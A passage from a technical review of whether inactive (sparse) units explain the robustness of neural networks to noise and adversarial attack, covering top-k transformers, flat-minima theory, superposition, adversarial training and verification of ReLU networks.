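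Larger models had a smaller percentage of active units, but in the wider ones the number of active units rose. Whether the wider models are sparser therefore depends on whether one measures sparsity by percentage or by number.

### Sparsity without anything to learn

Li and colleagues tested whether a network needs few units per input because it has found compact structure in its data. They removed that structure by training ViT on photographs with random labels, and then on images made of random pixels. In both cases fewer than 10% of the units in every layer were active after training. In a third test they generated a new random image and label each time, so that the network could not memorise anything. Some middle layers then had 10 to 20% of their units active, which is more than usual but still far below the initial 50%.

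In simpler networks with one hidden layer, trained on an unlimited supply of random images the size of MNIST digits, the share of active units fell close to zero while accuracy stayed at the 10% expected from guessing. A network can therefore be extremely sparse without having learned anything, so a low share of active units is not by itself a sign that the network understands its inputs, let alone that it will handle corrupted ones well.

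### The push towards zero at the start of training

Li and colleagues instead favour the explanation that training itself reduces the activity of active units, whatever the data. They prove a version of this for the last hidden layer at the moment training begins.

Let hᵢ be the output of unit i, and let vᵢ be the list of its outgoing weights, one for each output of the network. The network's output is then f = Σ hⱼvⱼ. With a target y and the squared error ½‖f − y‖², the gradient for the input sum zᵢ of an active unit is

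∂error/∂zᵢ = (f − y)·vᵢ = hᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σ hⱼ(vⱼ·vᵢ) − y·vᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other units. Now average over the random starting values of the outgoing weights. These have mean zero, different units' weights are uncorrelated, and none of them depend on the target. The second and third terms average to zero, which leaves

average gradient = hᵢ × average of ‖vᵢ‖²

Both factors are positive. Training moves against the gradient, so on average it lowers the input sum of every active unit.

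The cancellation can be seen in a network with a single output f, a target of 1 and two active units that both output 1. Each outgoing weight is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The gradient for the first unit is (f − 1) times its own weight. When both weights are 0.5, f is 1 and the gradient is 0. When only the first is 0.5, f is 0 and the gradient is −0.5. When only the second is 0.5, f is again 0 but the gradient is 0.5. When both are −0.5, f is −1 and the gradient is 1. The average of the four gradients is 0.25, which equals the unit's output (1) times its average squared weight (0.25). Training would push the unit up in the one case where the gradient is negative, so the theorem describes a tendency across many units rather than a rule for each one.

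A ReLU unit gets no gradient from inputs that leave it inactive, so training on those inputs doesn't directly reactivate it. This may help explain why activity stays low.

Li and colleagues also prove the result for cross-entropy, the error measure that most classifiers use. But the proof covers only the first update, because after that the outgoing weights depend on the targets. It also gives the direction of the change but not its size, so it doesn't explain why T5 ends up at 3% rather than 30%. For the rest of training, the evidence is the measured curve, which falls early and then stays roughly level.

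### A cap on active units

Li and colleagues add a step after each ReLU that keeps the k largest outputs in the layer unchanged and sets the rest to zero, both during and after training. They call the resulting model a top-k transformer. They trained a ViT this way with k = 128, which is 4.2% of the units in a layer, on the version of ImageNet with 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

They then tested robustness to noise in the training labels and in the test images. For the label test, they replaced 40% or 80% of the training labels with random ones. For the image test, they trained on correct labels and added three kinds of random noise to the test images: Gaussian noise on the pixel values, impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) and shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in poor light). They also measured calibration error, the gap between how confident the network is and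 how often it is right.

| Test | Ordinary ViT | At most 128 units active |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 74.85% | 74.83% |
| Accuracy after 40% random training labels | 59.44% | 62.13% |
| Accuracy after 80% random training labels | 25.35% | 30.80% |
| Accuracy under Gaussian noise | 39.54% | 42.29% |
| Accuracy under impulse noise | 37.37% | 40.07% |
| Accuracy under shot noise | 38.56% | 40.68% |
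| Calibration error (lower is better) | 8.42% | 7.48% |

The cap barely reduced accuracy on clean images and improved it in every other test, although the researchers had not tuned any training settings to favour it. The gains under image noise were 2 to 3 percentage points, small compared with the more than 30 points that both networks still lost relative to clean images.

The gain was largest with 80% random labels, but it would have been smaller if the ordinary network had been stopped at its peak. From about step 45,000, that network's test accuracy fell while it continued to memorise false labels, whereas the capped network improved until the end.

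### What the cap can and cannot explain

The two networks differ only in the cap, so the cap caused the differences in their results, apart from any chance variation between runs. The results are single figures with no measure of that variation. It is harder to say whether *inactivity* caused the differences. The ordinary ViT already had only 5.67% of its units active on average, about 174 per layer, so this compares a sparse network with a slightly sparser one. Besides switching units off, the cap lowers the layer's total output and changes which units learn from which examples, so the capped network ends training with different weights.

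A second set of experiments in the same paper helps separate these effects. Li and colleagues replaced the cap with a penalty added to the training error, either on the sum of the units' outputs (L1) or on their Euclidean length (L2), and varied its strength.

| Network | Units active | Clean images | Gaussian noise | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.67% | 74.85% | 39.54% | 8.42% |
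| L1, strength 0.001 | 5.39% | 75.03% | 42.42% | 7.75% |
| L1, strength 0.01 | 4.52% | 74.98% | 42.78% | 6.86% |
| L1, strength 0.1 | 3.34% | 74.55% | 41.90% | 6.28% |
| L1, strength 1 | 1.60% | 73.21% | 40.26% | 6.34% |
| L2, strength 0.01 | 5.22% | 75.03% | 41.26% | 7.66% |
| L2, strength 0.1 | 4.43% | 74.67% | 40.48% | 7.64% |

Robustness did not rise as the share of active units fell, which suggests that inactivity did not cause the gains. The weakest L1 penalty lowered the active share only from 5.67% to 5.39%, yet it brought a gain of 2.9 points under Gaussian noise, more than the cap did. The strongest L1 penalty cut the active share to 1.60% but brought a gain of only 0.7 points. The L1 network with 4.52% of its units active did 2.3 points better than the L2 network with 4.43%.

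Li and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion from that last pair. They think suppressing small outputs is what matters, because an L2 penalty acts mostly on large outputs, while an L1 penalty has relatively more effect on small ones. That is plausible, since a cap or an L1 penalty would remove weak responses to noise. But the table is equally consistent with any mild restraint on the units' outputs making a network less sensitive to noise, with the extra zeros mainly a by-product.

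The three kinds of noise make up only 15 of the 75 corruptions in the benchmark the test images came from. Others, such as blur and fog, disturb an image quite differently.

### Flat minima

Another group has tried to explain sparsity and robustness together. Training adjusts a network's weights to find a minimum of the training error. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the error, and sharp if they raise it steeply. Training steps are noisy because they estimate the gradient from small random batches of examples, and many researchers think this noise moves networks out of sharp minima and leaves them in flat ones.

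In *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023) argue that training that favours flat minima should also favour sparsity. If the weights of an early layer change slightly, the inputs to later layers change slightly too. At a flat minimum this barely raises the error, so the later layers must be able to tolerate some disturbance in their inputs. A small disturbance can pass through a ReLU unit only if the unit is active, so keeping most units off is one way to make the later layers tolerant.

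Peng and colleagues use "implicit adversarial robustness" to mean tolerance of disturbances to the hidden values, not of attacks on the input. They measure it by the gradient of the error with respect to those values, which describes only very small changes. A larger change can switch on a unit that was off, as with the 784-pixel unit whose input sum was −1. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge a second limitation, which is that changing a transformer's weights disturbs all the tokens in a correlated way, because the same weights apply to every token, whereas an attacker can alter each part of an image differently.

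### An equality and its limits

The later version, *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), drops adversarial robustness from its title and centres on an exact equality. The derivation takes a few lines for a network that processes one token at a time.

Suppose a layer receives the list of numbers x, and let g be the rate at which the error changes with a particular unit's output. If the unit is active, the gradient for its incoming weights is g times x, and the squared length of that gradient is g²‖x‖². If the unit is off, the gradient is zero. Add up the squared lengths over the whole layer, average over the training data and call the result S. Only active units contribute, so S is the average number of active units times the average contribution of an active unit. Rearranged, this gives

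average number of active units = S ÷ (average of g²‖x‖² over active units)

A lemma links S to flatness. For cross-entropy loss, S equals a measure of how sharply the error curves around the current weights, plus a similar curvature term for the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. Peng and colleagues call this sum "augmented flatness", although a larger value means a sharper landscape.

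The equality holds for any such ReLU network at any point in training, whether or not the network is robust. Suppose two of a layer's four units are active, with g equal to 0.1 and 0.3, and ‖x‖² is 10. Their contributions are 0.1 and 0.9, so S is 1.0 and the average contribution is 0.5. Their ratio is 2, the number of active units. If both values of g double, S becomes 4.0 and the average becomes 2.0. The landscape is then four times as sharp by this measure, but the number of active units is still 2. We therefore can't infer from a layer's sparsity that the network is in a flat region.

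Measurements by Peng and colleagues support this. They tracked both parts of the ratio while training ViT on small photographs and on ImageNet. S rose during training, and sparsity emerged because the denominator rose faster. Late in the ImageNet run, the share of active units rose again, and they suspect this was because the scale of the layers' inputs had shrunk. They say they have no theory of why the two quantities change as they do.

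For networks that process many tokens at once, the equality holds for an imaginary copy of the network in which each token has its own set of weights. Peng and colleagues relate the S of this copy to robustness against very small, random, independent disturbances of each token's weights, which amount to random noise on the hidden values. This connects sparsity to robustness against one form of noise, though the factor g²‖x‖² can still offset the effect of sparsity. The result has no direct bearing on corrupted images and is even less relevant to images that an attacker has altered.

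### Zero output or no response

An experiment by Peng and colleagues suggests that training may favor insensitivity to small input changes rather than zero outputs. With ReLU, a unit whose output is zero also doesn't respond to small changes in its input, so the two properties can't be separated. Peng and colleagues therefore designed activation functions with a flat stretch on which the output is constant but not zero, and trained ViT with them on small photographs. They also added a trainable bias for each token to strengthen the effect. In most of the hidden layers, at least 70% of the outputs were nonzero, so the network was not sparse by the usual count. Yet in the deeper layers, at least 70% of the units were on the flat stretch, where small changes in their inputs did not affect their outputs.

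If anything here makes a network tolerate small disturbances, it is the units that don't respond to them. In a ReLU network these units output zero, but with other activation functions they can output other values, so a count of zeros would miss them.

They also used the equality to design sparser transformers, with a steeper activation function, the extra biases and a lower limit on the scale of the layers' inputs. On ImageNet, the share of units active on test images fell from 8.7% to 5.5%, and accuracy fell from 77.35% to 76.77%. Some of the added sparsity on training data did not carry over to test data. They judged these models by accuracy or error on ordinary test data, so the results add nothing to Li and colleagues' evidence about noise.

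Their unmodified T5-Base had about 30% of its units active. This is ten times the share that Li and colleagues reported for a model of the same design, trained for the same number of steps on text from the same collection. Whatever the reason, networks of the same type can have very different shares of active units.

Training a network to tolerate disturbances may also make it sparse. According to Peng and colleagues' review, Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that adding noise to training examples makes networks sparser, and Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found the same for a training method designed to find flat minima. Such training could therefore make a network both sparse and robust without the sparsity contributing to the robustness.

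### Sparse weights and sparse inputs

Claims that "sparsity" protects against deliberate attack often refer to sparse weights rather than sparse activations. Li and colleagues note that many papers have found compressed networks to be more robust to attacks or to false labels, but that none of these papers is about sparse activations. Compression typically sets many weights to zero permanently, for every input. A unit with 90% of its weights at zero may still fire on every image. Activation sparsity does not require any weights to be zero, and the set of inactive units varies from one input to the next.

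Removing a unit's weights makes it more robust by limiting how far an attacker can move its input sum. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.1 can move the 784-pixel unit's sum by 3.92. If an engineer removes all but 78 of the weights and the rest keep their size, the same attack can move the sum by only 0.39, which is too little to switch on a unit whose input sum is −1. Retraining may enlarge the remaining weights and undo part of this protection. A unit that is merely silent on most images lacks this protection because the attacker can still use all 784 weights.

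The word can also describe the input. Peng and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Ren and colleagues report that small groups of image patches account for most of the output of some well-trained models. This result concerns which parts of an image matter and doesn't show how many units fire.

### Defences that switch units off

Researchers had tried sparse activations as a defence against attack several years before the work on transformers. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) kept a random selection of units each time a network processed an image, with larger outputs more likely to be kept. They set the other units to zero and scaled up the remaining outputs. The method could be applied to a trained network without retraining, and they reported higher accuracy under attack than without it.

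Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2020), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced the ReLU with a rule that keeps a fixed share of the largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. This is essentially the operation in the top-k transformer, applied to other image classifiers. They too reported large gains in accuracy under attack, with and without adversarial training.

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng's rule makes a network's output jump. Suppose the rule keeps only the larger of two outputs, 1.00 from unit A and 0.99 from unit B. The next layer receives 1.00 from A and nothing from B. If a slight change to the image raises B's output by 0.02, the next layer instead receives nothing from A and 1.01 from B. The gradient at the original image doesn't reflect this jump, because it describes only the effect of changes too small to alter which unit is kept. An attack that relies on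 the gradient will therefore often go wrong in such a network, as Xiao, Zhong and Zheng intended.

But an attack can fail even when harmful changes to the input exist, because a poor gradient makes them harder to find. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine recently published defences depended on this effect, including stochastic activation pruning. When they adapted their attack to allow for that method's random choice of units, the defended network's accuracy on small colour photographs fell to 0%, with no pixel changing by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

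Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) did the same for 13 later defences, including k-winners-take-all, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. An attack designed to account for the jumps removed most of the robustness that Xiao, Zhong and Zheng had reported. In both cases the original figures were very loose upper bounds on robustness.

The top-k transformer's gains under noise are consistent with this. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they are unlikely to lift many weak units past the strong ones, whereas an attacker's changes can. Li and colleagues tested their capped network only on random noise. Given what happened to k-winners-take-all, there is little reason to expect the cap to also protect against an attacker who knows about it.

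## What adversarial training changes in the hidden units

Forcing units off has mostly failed as a defence against deliberate attack, while adversarial training has done much better. *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (Suri and Evans, 2020) reports an attack that fooled an ordinary image classifier on 97.8% of small photographs and an adversarially trained one on 34.8%. If inactive units help a network withstand attack, the effect should be visible in adversarially trained networks. Several groups have looked for differences in these networks' hidden units, at first one unit at a time and later in the features that units share.

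### How far an attack moves a unit

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measured how much an attack changes each unit's output. Take N images x₁ to x_N, let xᵢ′ be the attacked version of xᵢ, and let h be the unit's output. Then

sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ |h(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ′)|

Their networks are convolutional, so a "neuron" is a filter that produces a grid of outputs, and the full formula also averages over the grid. A unit that outputs 0 on a photograph and 1.5 on its attacked version has a sensitivity of 1.5 on that pair. A unit that outputs 0 on both has a sensitivity of 0, but so does a unit that outputs 2 on both, so low sensitivity can come from either inactivity or steady activity.

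Zhang and colleagues found that the units whose activity changed most under attack also contributed most to the wrong answers. Units in adversarially trained networks were less sensitive to attack, and they concluded that adversarial training works mainly by reducing this sensitivity. They then tried to reduce it directly by training networks so that the most sensitive units responded similarly to an image and its attacked version. They reported that this made networks more robust than the best adversarial training of the time.

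The link between sensitivity and robustness is weaker evidence than it looks. If a network gives the same answer under attack, its hidden values have usually changed less too, so low sensitivity is partly another measure of the robustness it is meant to explain. Sensitivity also depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles the unit's sensitivity without changing the function the network computes.

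Suri and Evans measured sensitivity from the other end. For each unit in the last hidden layer, they calculated how far its output would have to move, with everything else fixed, before the network changed its answer:

distance = (score of the right class − score of the rival class) ÷ (unit's weight to the rival − unit's weight to the right class)

One measure of a hidden unit's sensitivity is how far its activation must move to erase the correct class's lead over another class. The shorter the distance, the more sensitive the unit. If the lead is 3 points and the unit's weights to the two classes differ by 0.5, the activation must move by 6. By this measure, ordinary and adversarially trained networks looked much alike.

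Both findings can be true, because adversarial training may reduce how much an attack changes the units' activations without much affecting how much change is needed to alter the network's answer. Zhang and colleagues measured the first quantity, and Suri and Evans measured the second.

Suri and Evans removed the most sensitive 20% of units, hoping to make networks more robust, but accuracy fell by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2022) instead proposes strengthening the "fragile" filters in a network's first layer. Its only test is a one-step attack, which is too weak to establish much.

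### More features than dimensions

Comparing single units can also miss a feature that is spread over many of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using very small networks trained to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it.

In the simplest case, one hidden unit stores two features, x₁ and x₂, with weights 1 and −1. Features stored in opposite directions like this are called antipodal. The unit's value is h = x₁ − x₂, and two ReLU outputs recover the features as max(0, h) and max(0, −h). For the input (0.8, 0), h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. For (0.8, 0.5), h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so both are wrong. This works as long as the two features rarely occur together.

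Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a version with 100 features and 20 hidden units:

h = Wx, reconstruction = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each feature has its own direction in the 20-dimensional hidden space. At most 20 directions can be at right angles to one another, so if the model stores all 100 features, some must overlap. Before the bias and the ReLU, the output for a feature is its own value plus interference, the unwanted contribution from every overlapping feature that is present. A negative bias lets the ReLU turn small amounts of interference into zero, so inactive outputs in this model do filter out ordinary interference.

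An attacker can defeat the filter by raising the features that overlap positively with the target and lowering those that overlap negatively, so that their contributions add up, as they did for the unit with 784 pixels. Suppose all 100 directions have length 1 and are spread as evenly as possible, which makes the typical overlap about 0.2. An attack of length ε can then change the sum for one feature by √(100/20) × ε, or about 2.2ε, compared with at most ε if the directions didn't overlap. Four fifths of that attack's squared length goes into features other than the target.

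Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made the same kind of calculation for small linear classifiers. They predicted that the best attack changes each input in proportion to how its direction lines up with the difference between the two classes' directions. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) between the predicted attacks and those found by a standard search was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

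Gorton and Lewis varied how often each feature was present, from 100% to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and models with more superposition were more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability dipped where the model stored its features in antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues had already seen the overall pattern but hesitated to say how much of real networks' vulnerability it explains.

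Gorton and Lewis then trained the same models adversarially. These models stored fewer features per dimension, and in the pair they examined closely, the adversarially trained model's features overlapped about half as much on average as the ordinary model's. The adversarially trained models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the amount doesn't fully explain robustness. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters too.

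Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis looked for indirect evidence of it in ResNet18, a standard image classifier. They trained sparse autoencoders on the network's activations and found that activations from more robust versions were easier to reconstruct. In the network's last stage, an average of 126 autoencoder features were active on clean images, compared with 128 on images altered by a one-step attack and 351 on images altered by a many-step attack. Many features that are inactive on ordinary photographs can therefore become active under a many-step attack.

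### Which features training drops

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it makes a network stop using non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features*, use this term for patterns in images that predict the right label but that a small change can erase or reverse.

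To test this, Elimadi used the model with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and multiplied 30 of the features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. A feature counted as dropped if its direction shrank below 0.01 in length. The test was run at four sparsity levels, with each feature absent from 78%, 80%, 88% or 90% of inputs. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level, while the ordinary model kept all 100 features at 88% and 90%.

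The data almost guarantee this match. The attack's length is 10% of the average input's length, nearly all of which comes from the strong features. Based on the recipe for the data, the attack's length is about 1.4 at the lowest sparsity level and 0.9 at the highest. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, and all the weak features in a typical input have a combined length of about 0.7 at the lowest level and 0.5 at the highest. An attacker could therefore erase every weak feature at once with about half of the available change, but couldn't erase even one strong feature, which is at least 4.7 when present.

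The model also loses little by ignoring the weak features, because its error is the squared difference between its reconstruction and the original, and these features make up only 0.26% of the data's squared magnitude. A classifier could lose more by ignoring a faint pattern, which may be the best clue to the label. Ilyas and colleagues describe features that are brittle but highly predictive, whereas Elimadi's weak features are only brittle.

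Elimadi's other experiment gave all features the same strength. Adversarial training again dropped more features than ordinary training, so built-in weakness isn't the only possible cause. But Elimadi chose the four sparsity levels because the difference appears there, and excluded higher and lower levels, where it largely disappears. Elimadi also found that the dropped features overlapped more with the others, but only after rescaling every direction to the same length. If a direction has shrunk almost to nothing, its measured overlap may be mostly noise.

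Dropping a feature also differs from silencing a unit. Once a feature's weights are close to zero, its output no longer depends on the input. The constant output that minimizes the error is the feature's average, which is slightly above zero. The output unit is then unresponsive but not silent, like the units in Peng and colleagues' transformers whose activation functions had a flat stretch above zero. The 20 hidden units have no activation function, so nothing in the experiment forces them towards zero.

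### Networks that gain features

If adversarial training worked by removing features, robust networks should always have fewer of them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that they don't. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity. They then defined

effective number of features = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

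Four features with equal shares of the activity count as 4. If one has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each, the four count as about 2.6, because the rarely used features add less.

In small image classifiers with two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, in some cases doubling it. With ten classes, the number fell by up to 60%. Networks with one hidden layer of 8 units lost effective features on every task, but those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in late layers rose as much as fourfold.

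Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attack, while one with too little capacity has to reduce the number of features. This might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 had to distinguish 1,000 classes and may have had too little capacity. But the two groups used different measures, and neither measured superposition directly. Bereska and colleagues also report exceptions they can't explain, including networks that gained features under mild adversarial training and lost them under stronger training. Still, robustness can evidently improve while the number of features rises, so having fewer features can't explain robustness in every network.

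### Simpler activity in a language model

A second preprint, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026), compares two versions of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Both continued training on the same billion tokens, one normally and one adversarially. The attack altered the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, not the text. It raised the normally trained model's prediction error by 1.64 and the adversarially trained model's by only 0.36.

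Sparse autoencoders of equal size reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65% less error than the ordinary model's. The gap was about 12% after rescaling, so a difference in activation size doesn't explain it. Elimadi also counted the autoencoder features active at the relevant words when each model predicted who receives something, as in "After Anna and Ben arrived, Ben gave a book to". The ordinary model had 1,612 and the robust model had 1,196, and both predicted the right name more than 99% of the time.

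To test whether the robust model needs fewer internal connections for this task as well, Elimadi kept the most important connections, fed the rest values from a sentence with the names swapped, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained.

| Share of the preference recovered | Connections needed, ordinary model | Connections needed, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
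| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Whether the robust model counts as simpler depends on how complete an account one wants. The ordinary model needed fewer connections than the robust model for a 70% account, but eight times as many for a 95% account. Elimadi tried only certain numbers of connections, so the ties are approximate. The robust model's advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared with other attack strengths and with a second collection of text, but this was the only task on which the two models performed equally well. On a task about ordering years, the robust model scored 0.44 and the ordinary model 0.67.

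These counts do not measure inactive units, because GPT-2 uses GELU, whose output is almost never exactly zero, and the features come from a second network trained on the model's activations. The results show that robust training can make a model's activity easier to describe, but they do not show whether more of its units are inactive.

### Sparse gradients with active units

Adversarial training also makes a classifier's input gradient sparser. This gradient measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel, and in an adversarially trained network, most pixels have almost no influence. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace the effect to the usual kind of attack, which can change every pixel by up to ε. For a single unit, the largest possible shift in the input sum is

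largest shift = ε × Σ |wᵢ|

which gives the earlier figure of 3.92 for the unit with 784 pixels. Training against such attacks therefore acts like a penalty on the sum of absolute gradients, and penalties of that kind tend to push many entries to zero. For networks with one hidden ReLU layer, Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for a training objective closely related to adversarial training. Their result describes a limit in which the data and the number of units grow without bound and the attack shrinks to nothing.

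A gradient can be sparse even when every hidden unit is active. Suppose two active units have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) on two pixels, and the network adds their outputs. The gradient is (2, 0). Both units respond to the second pixel, but their responses to it cancel, so it has no influence on the output.

### Whether silence is a cause or a result

Suri and Evans made the most direct comparison of inactivity. In the last hidden layer of their classifier for small photographs, adversarial training produced more zero activations than ordinary training. They also trained a third network with a penalty that discouraged it from relying heavily on any single unit, and nearly all of its units were active.

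All three networks were attacked with a standard many-step search and with a method that targets the 16 most sensitive units one at a time. Neither attack could change any pixel by more than 8/255 of its range.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Fooled by standard search | Fooled through 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial | 78.3% | 50.7% | 47.9% |
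| Penalty on reliance | 92.9% | 49.5% | 66.9% |

Suri and Evans describe the third network as more robust than the adversarially trained one, but this holds only against the standard search. The other attack succeeded on 66.9% of images, so the standard search had missed many weaknesses, and a better attack might find more. Stronger attacks also broke several defences based on sparse activations. But if even part of the third network's remaining robustness is real, a network can gain some resistance to attack while keeping nearly all of its units active.

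Inactivity therefore seems more likely to be a result of adversarial training than a cause of the robustness. An attack makes some features too unreliable to be worth computing, and when training reduces the weights on them, units that depended on those features may become inactive or output a constant value. If a network has capacity for more features, the same training can increase activity instead. Repeating adversarial training while preventing units from becoming inactive, then comparing the robustness, would settle the question, but none of these studies included that experiment.

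Suri and Evans's pruning results fit this explanation. They ranked 512 units by how much each could change the answer, and found that roughly the last 110 barely varied across the whole data set. Removing nearly half of the units, starting with the lowest-ranked, hardly changed accuracy or robustness. The robustness of such a network probably depends on how the remaining, active units respond to an altered image.

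## Proving robustness: units that stay off throughout a neighbourhood

Defences tested only by attack have often failed against better attacks. Formal verification replaces the attack with a proof. For an image x and a limit ε, a program called a verifier tries to establish that no allowed change lets a wrong class outscore the right one:

score of the right class at x′ − score of any other class at x′ > 0, for every x′ within ε of x

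Given enough time, an exact verifier either proves this or finds an image that violates it. Inactive units can make the proof much easier, because the verifier can ignore any unit that can't switch on anywhere near x.

### A network with three units

An example network has two inputs, three ReLU units and the output h₃ − 2h₂ − 5h₁. A positive output means "yes". The input is (0.5, 0.5), and each coordinate may change by up to ε = 0.1. If a first-layer unit has input weights wᵢ, its input sum can move by at most ε × Σ|wᵢ| in either direction, which gives an interval of possible values.

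| Unit | Weights | Bias | Sum at (0.5, 0.5) | Interval | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −1 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.3 to −0.7 | stably inactive |
| 2 | 1, 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | unstable |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.8 | stably active |

A unit is stable if it stays off, or stays on, for every allowed change to the input, and unstable if some changes switch it. Serra and colleagues used "stably inactive" for units that are off on every valid input. Here "stable" refers only to the neighbourhood of one input, so a unit that is stably off there may still fire on other inputs, as unit 1 would on (1, 0).

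Unit 1 stays off, so h₁ is 0. The intervals also show that h₃ is at least 1.2 and h₂ is at most 0.3, so the output is at least 1.2 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The output is therefore always above zero, which proves the answer can't change.

The figure of 0.6 is below the true minimum because no single input makes h₃ smallest and h₂ largest. Treating unit 2's two states separately gives the exact minimum, 1.2. The output is 1.8 − x₁ when unit 2 is on and x₁ + 2x₂ when it is off, and it is at least 1.2 in both cases.

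### Why unstable units are expensive

Unit 2 split the problem into two cases, and a second unstable unit could split each of those again. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that the network is linear and easy to check once every unit's state is fixed, but N units have up to 2ᴺ combinations of states. With 100 unstable units, that is up to about 10³⁰ cases. A stable unit, whether always on or always off, adds no cases, because the verifier can replace it with its input sum if it is on or with zero if it is off.

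Verifiers rarely need to check every combination. *Reluplex* (2017), an early exact method, splits a unit into cases only when necessary. Many later verifiers use branch and bound, which splits one unstable unit, recalculates the intervals in each half and stops checking any half already proved safe. As *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) points out, a unit that is unstable over the whole neighbourhood may be stable in part of it, so splitting one unit can make others stable too.

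Using cautious limits for each unstable unit is faster than splitting. *MUC-G4* (2025) warns that such approximations can produce false alarms. Plain intervals, the crudest version, already produce one in the small network at ε = 0.2, where they give a lower bound of −0.1 on the output although the true minimum is 0.9.

### When the inactive unit can switch on

Unit 1's largest possible input sum is −1 + 3ε, which becomes positive once ε exceeds 1/3.

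| ε | Largest input sum of unit 1 | Limit from intervals | True lowest output | True lowest output without unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −2.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

At ε = 0.4 an attacker can choose the input (0.9, 0.1). Then h₃ is 1.1, h₂ is 0.1 and h₁ is 0.2, so the output is 1.1 − 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.1 and the answer changes. The change is caused by unit 1's large negative outgoing weight. In the direction of this input, each extra 0.01 of ε lowers the output by 0.01 while unit 1 is off and by 0.16 once it is on. Deleting the unit would change nothing in the smaller neighbourhoods and would stop the answer from changing in this one. If its outgoing weight were +5 instead, the unit would raise the output here.

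A simple attack could miss this input. At (0.5, 0.5), a small increase in x₁ lowers the output, while a small change in x₂ has no effect. An attack that follows this gradient raises x₁ to 0.9, leaves x₂ unchanged and stops at an output of 0.9 with unit 1 still off. In a network this small, starting the attack from many random points would probably find the input. Random noise alone almost never finds such an input, since only about one in 7,000 points in the allowed square changes the answer.

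### Training networks to have stable units

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, tried to make networks easier to verify by changing how they were trained. For an adversarially trained MNIST digit classifier, the verifier could prove only 19% of the first 100 images robust with an hour for each. After they penalised large weights and removed very small ones, it could prove 89% of all 10,000 test images robust with two minutes for each.

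They then replaced each unit with zero if it was on for fewer than 10% of the training images, and made it purely linear if it was off for fewer than 10%. The average number of unstable units per image fell from 503 to 278, while accuracy under a standard attack fell from 95.38% to 95.12%. Removing rarely active units therefore did little measurable harm in this network, at least against that attack.

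Their main technique adds a penalty for instability to the training error. If l and u are the lower and upper ends of a unit's interval, then

penalty = −tanh(1 + u × l)

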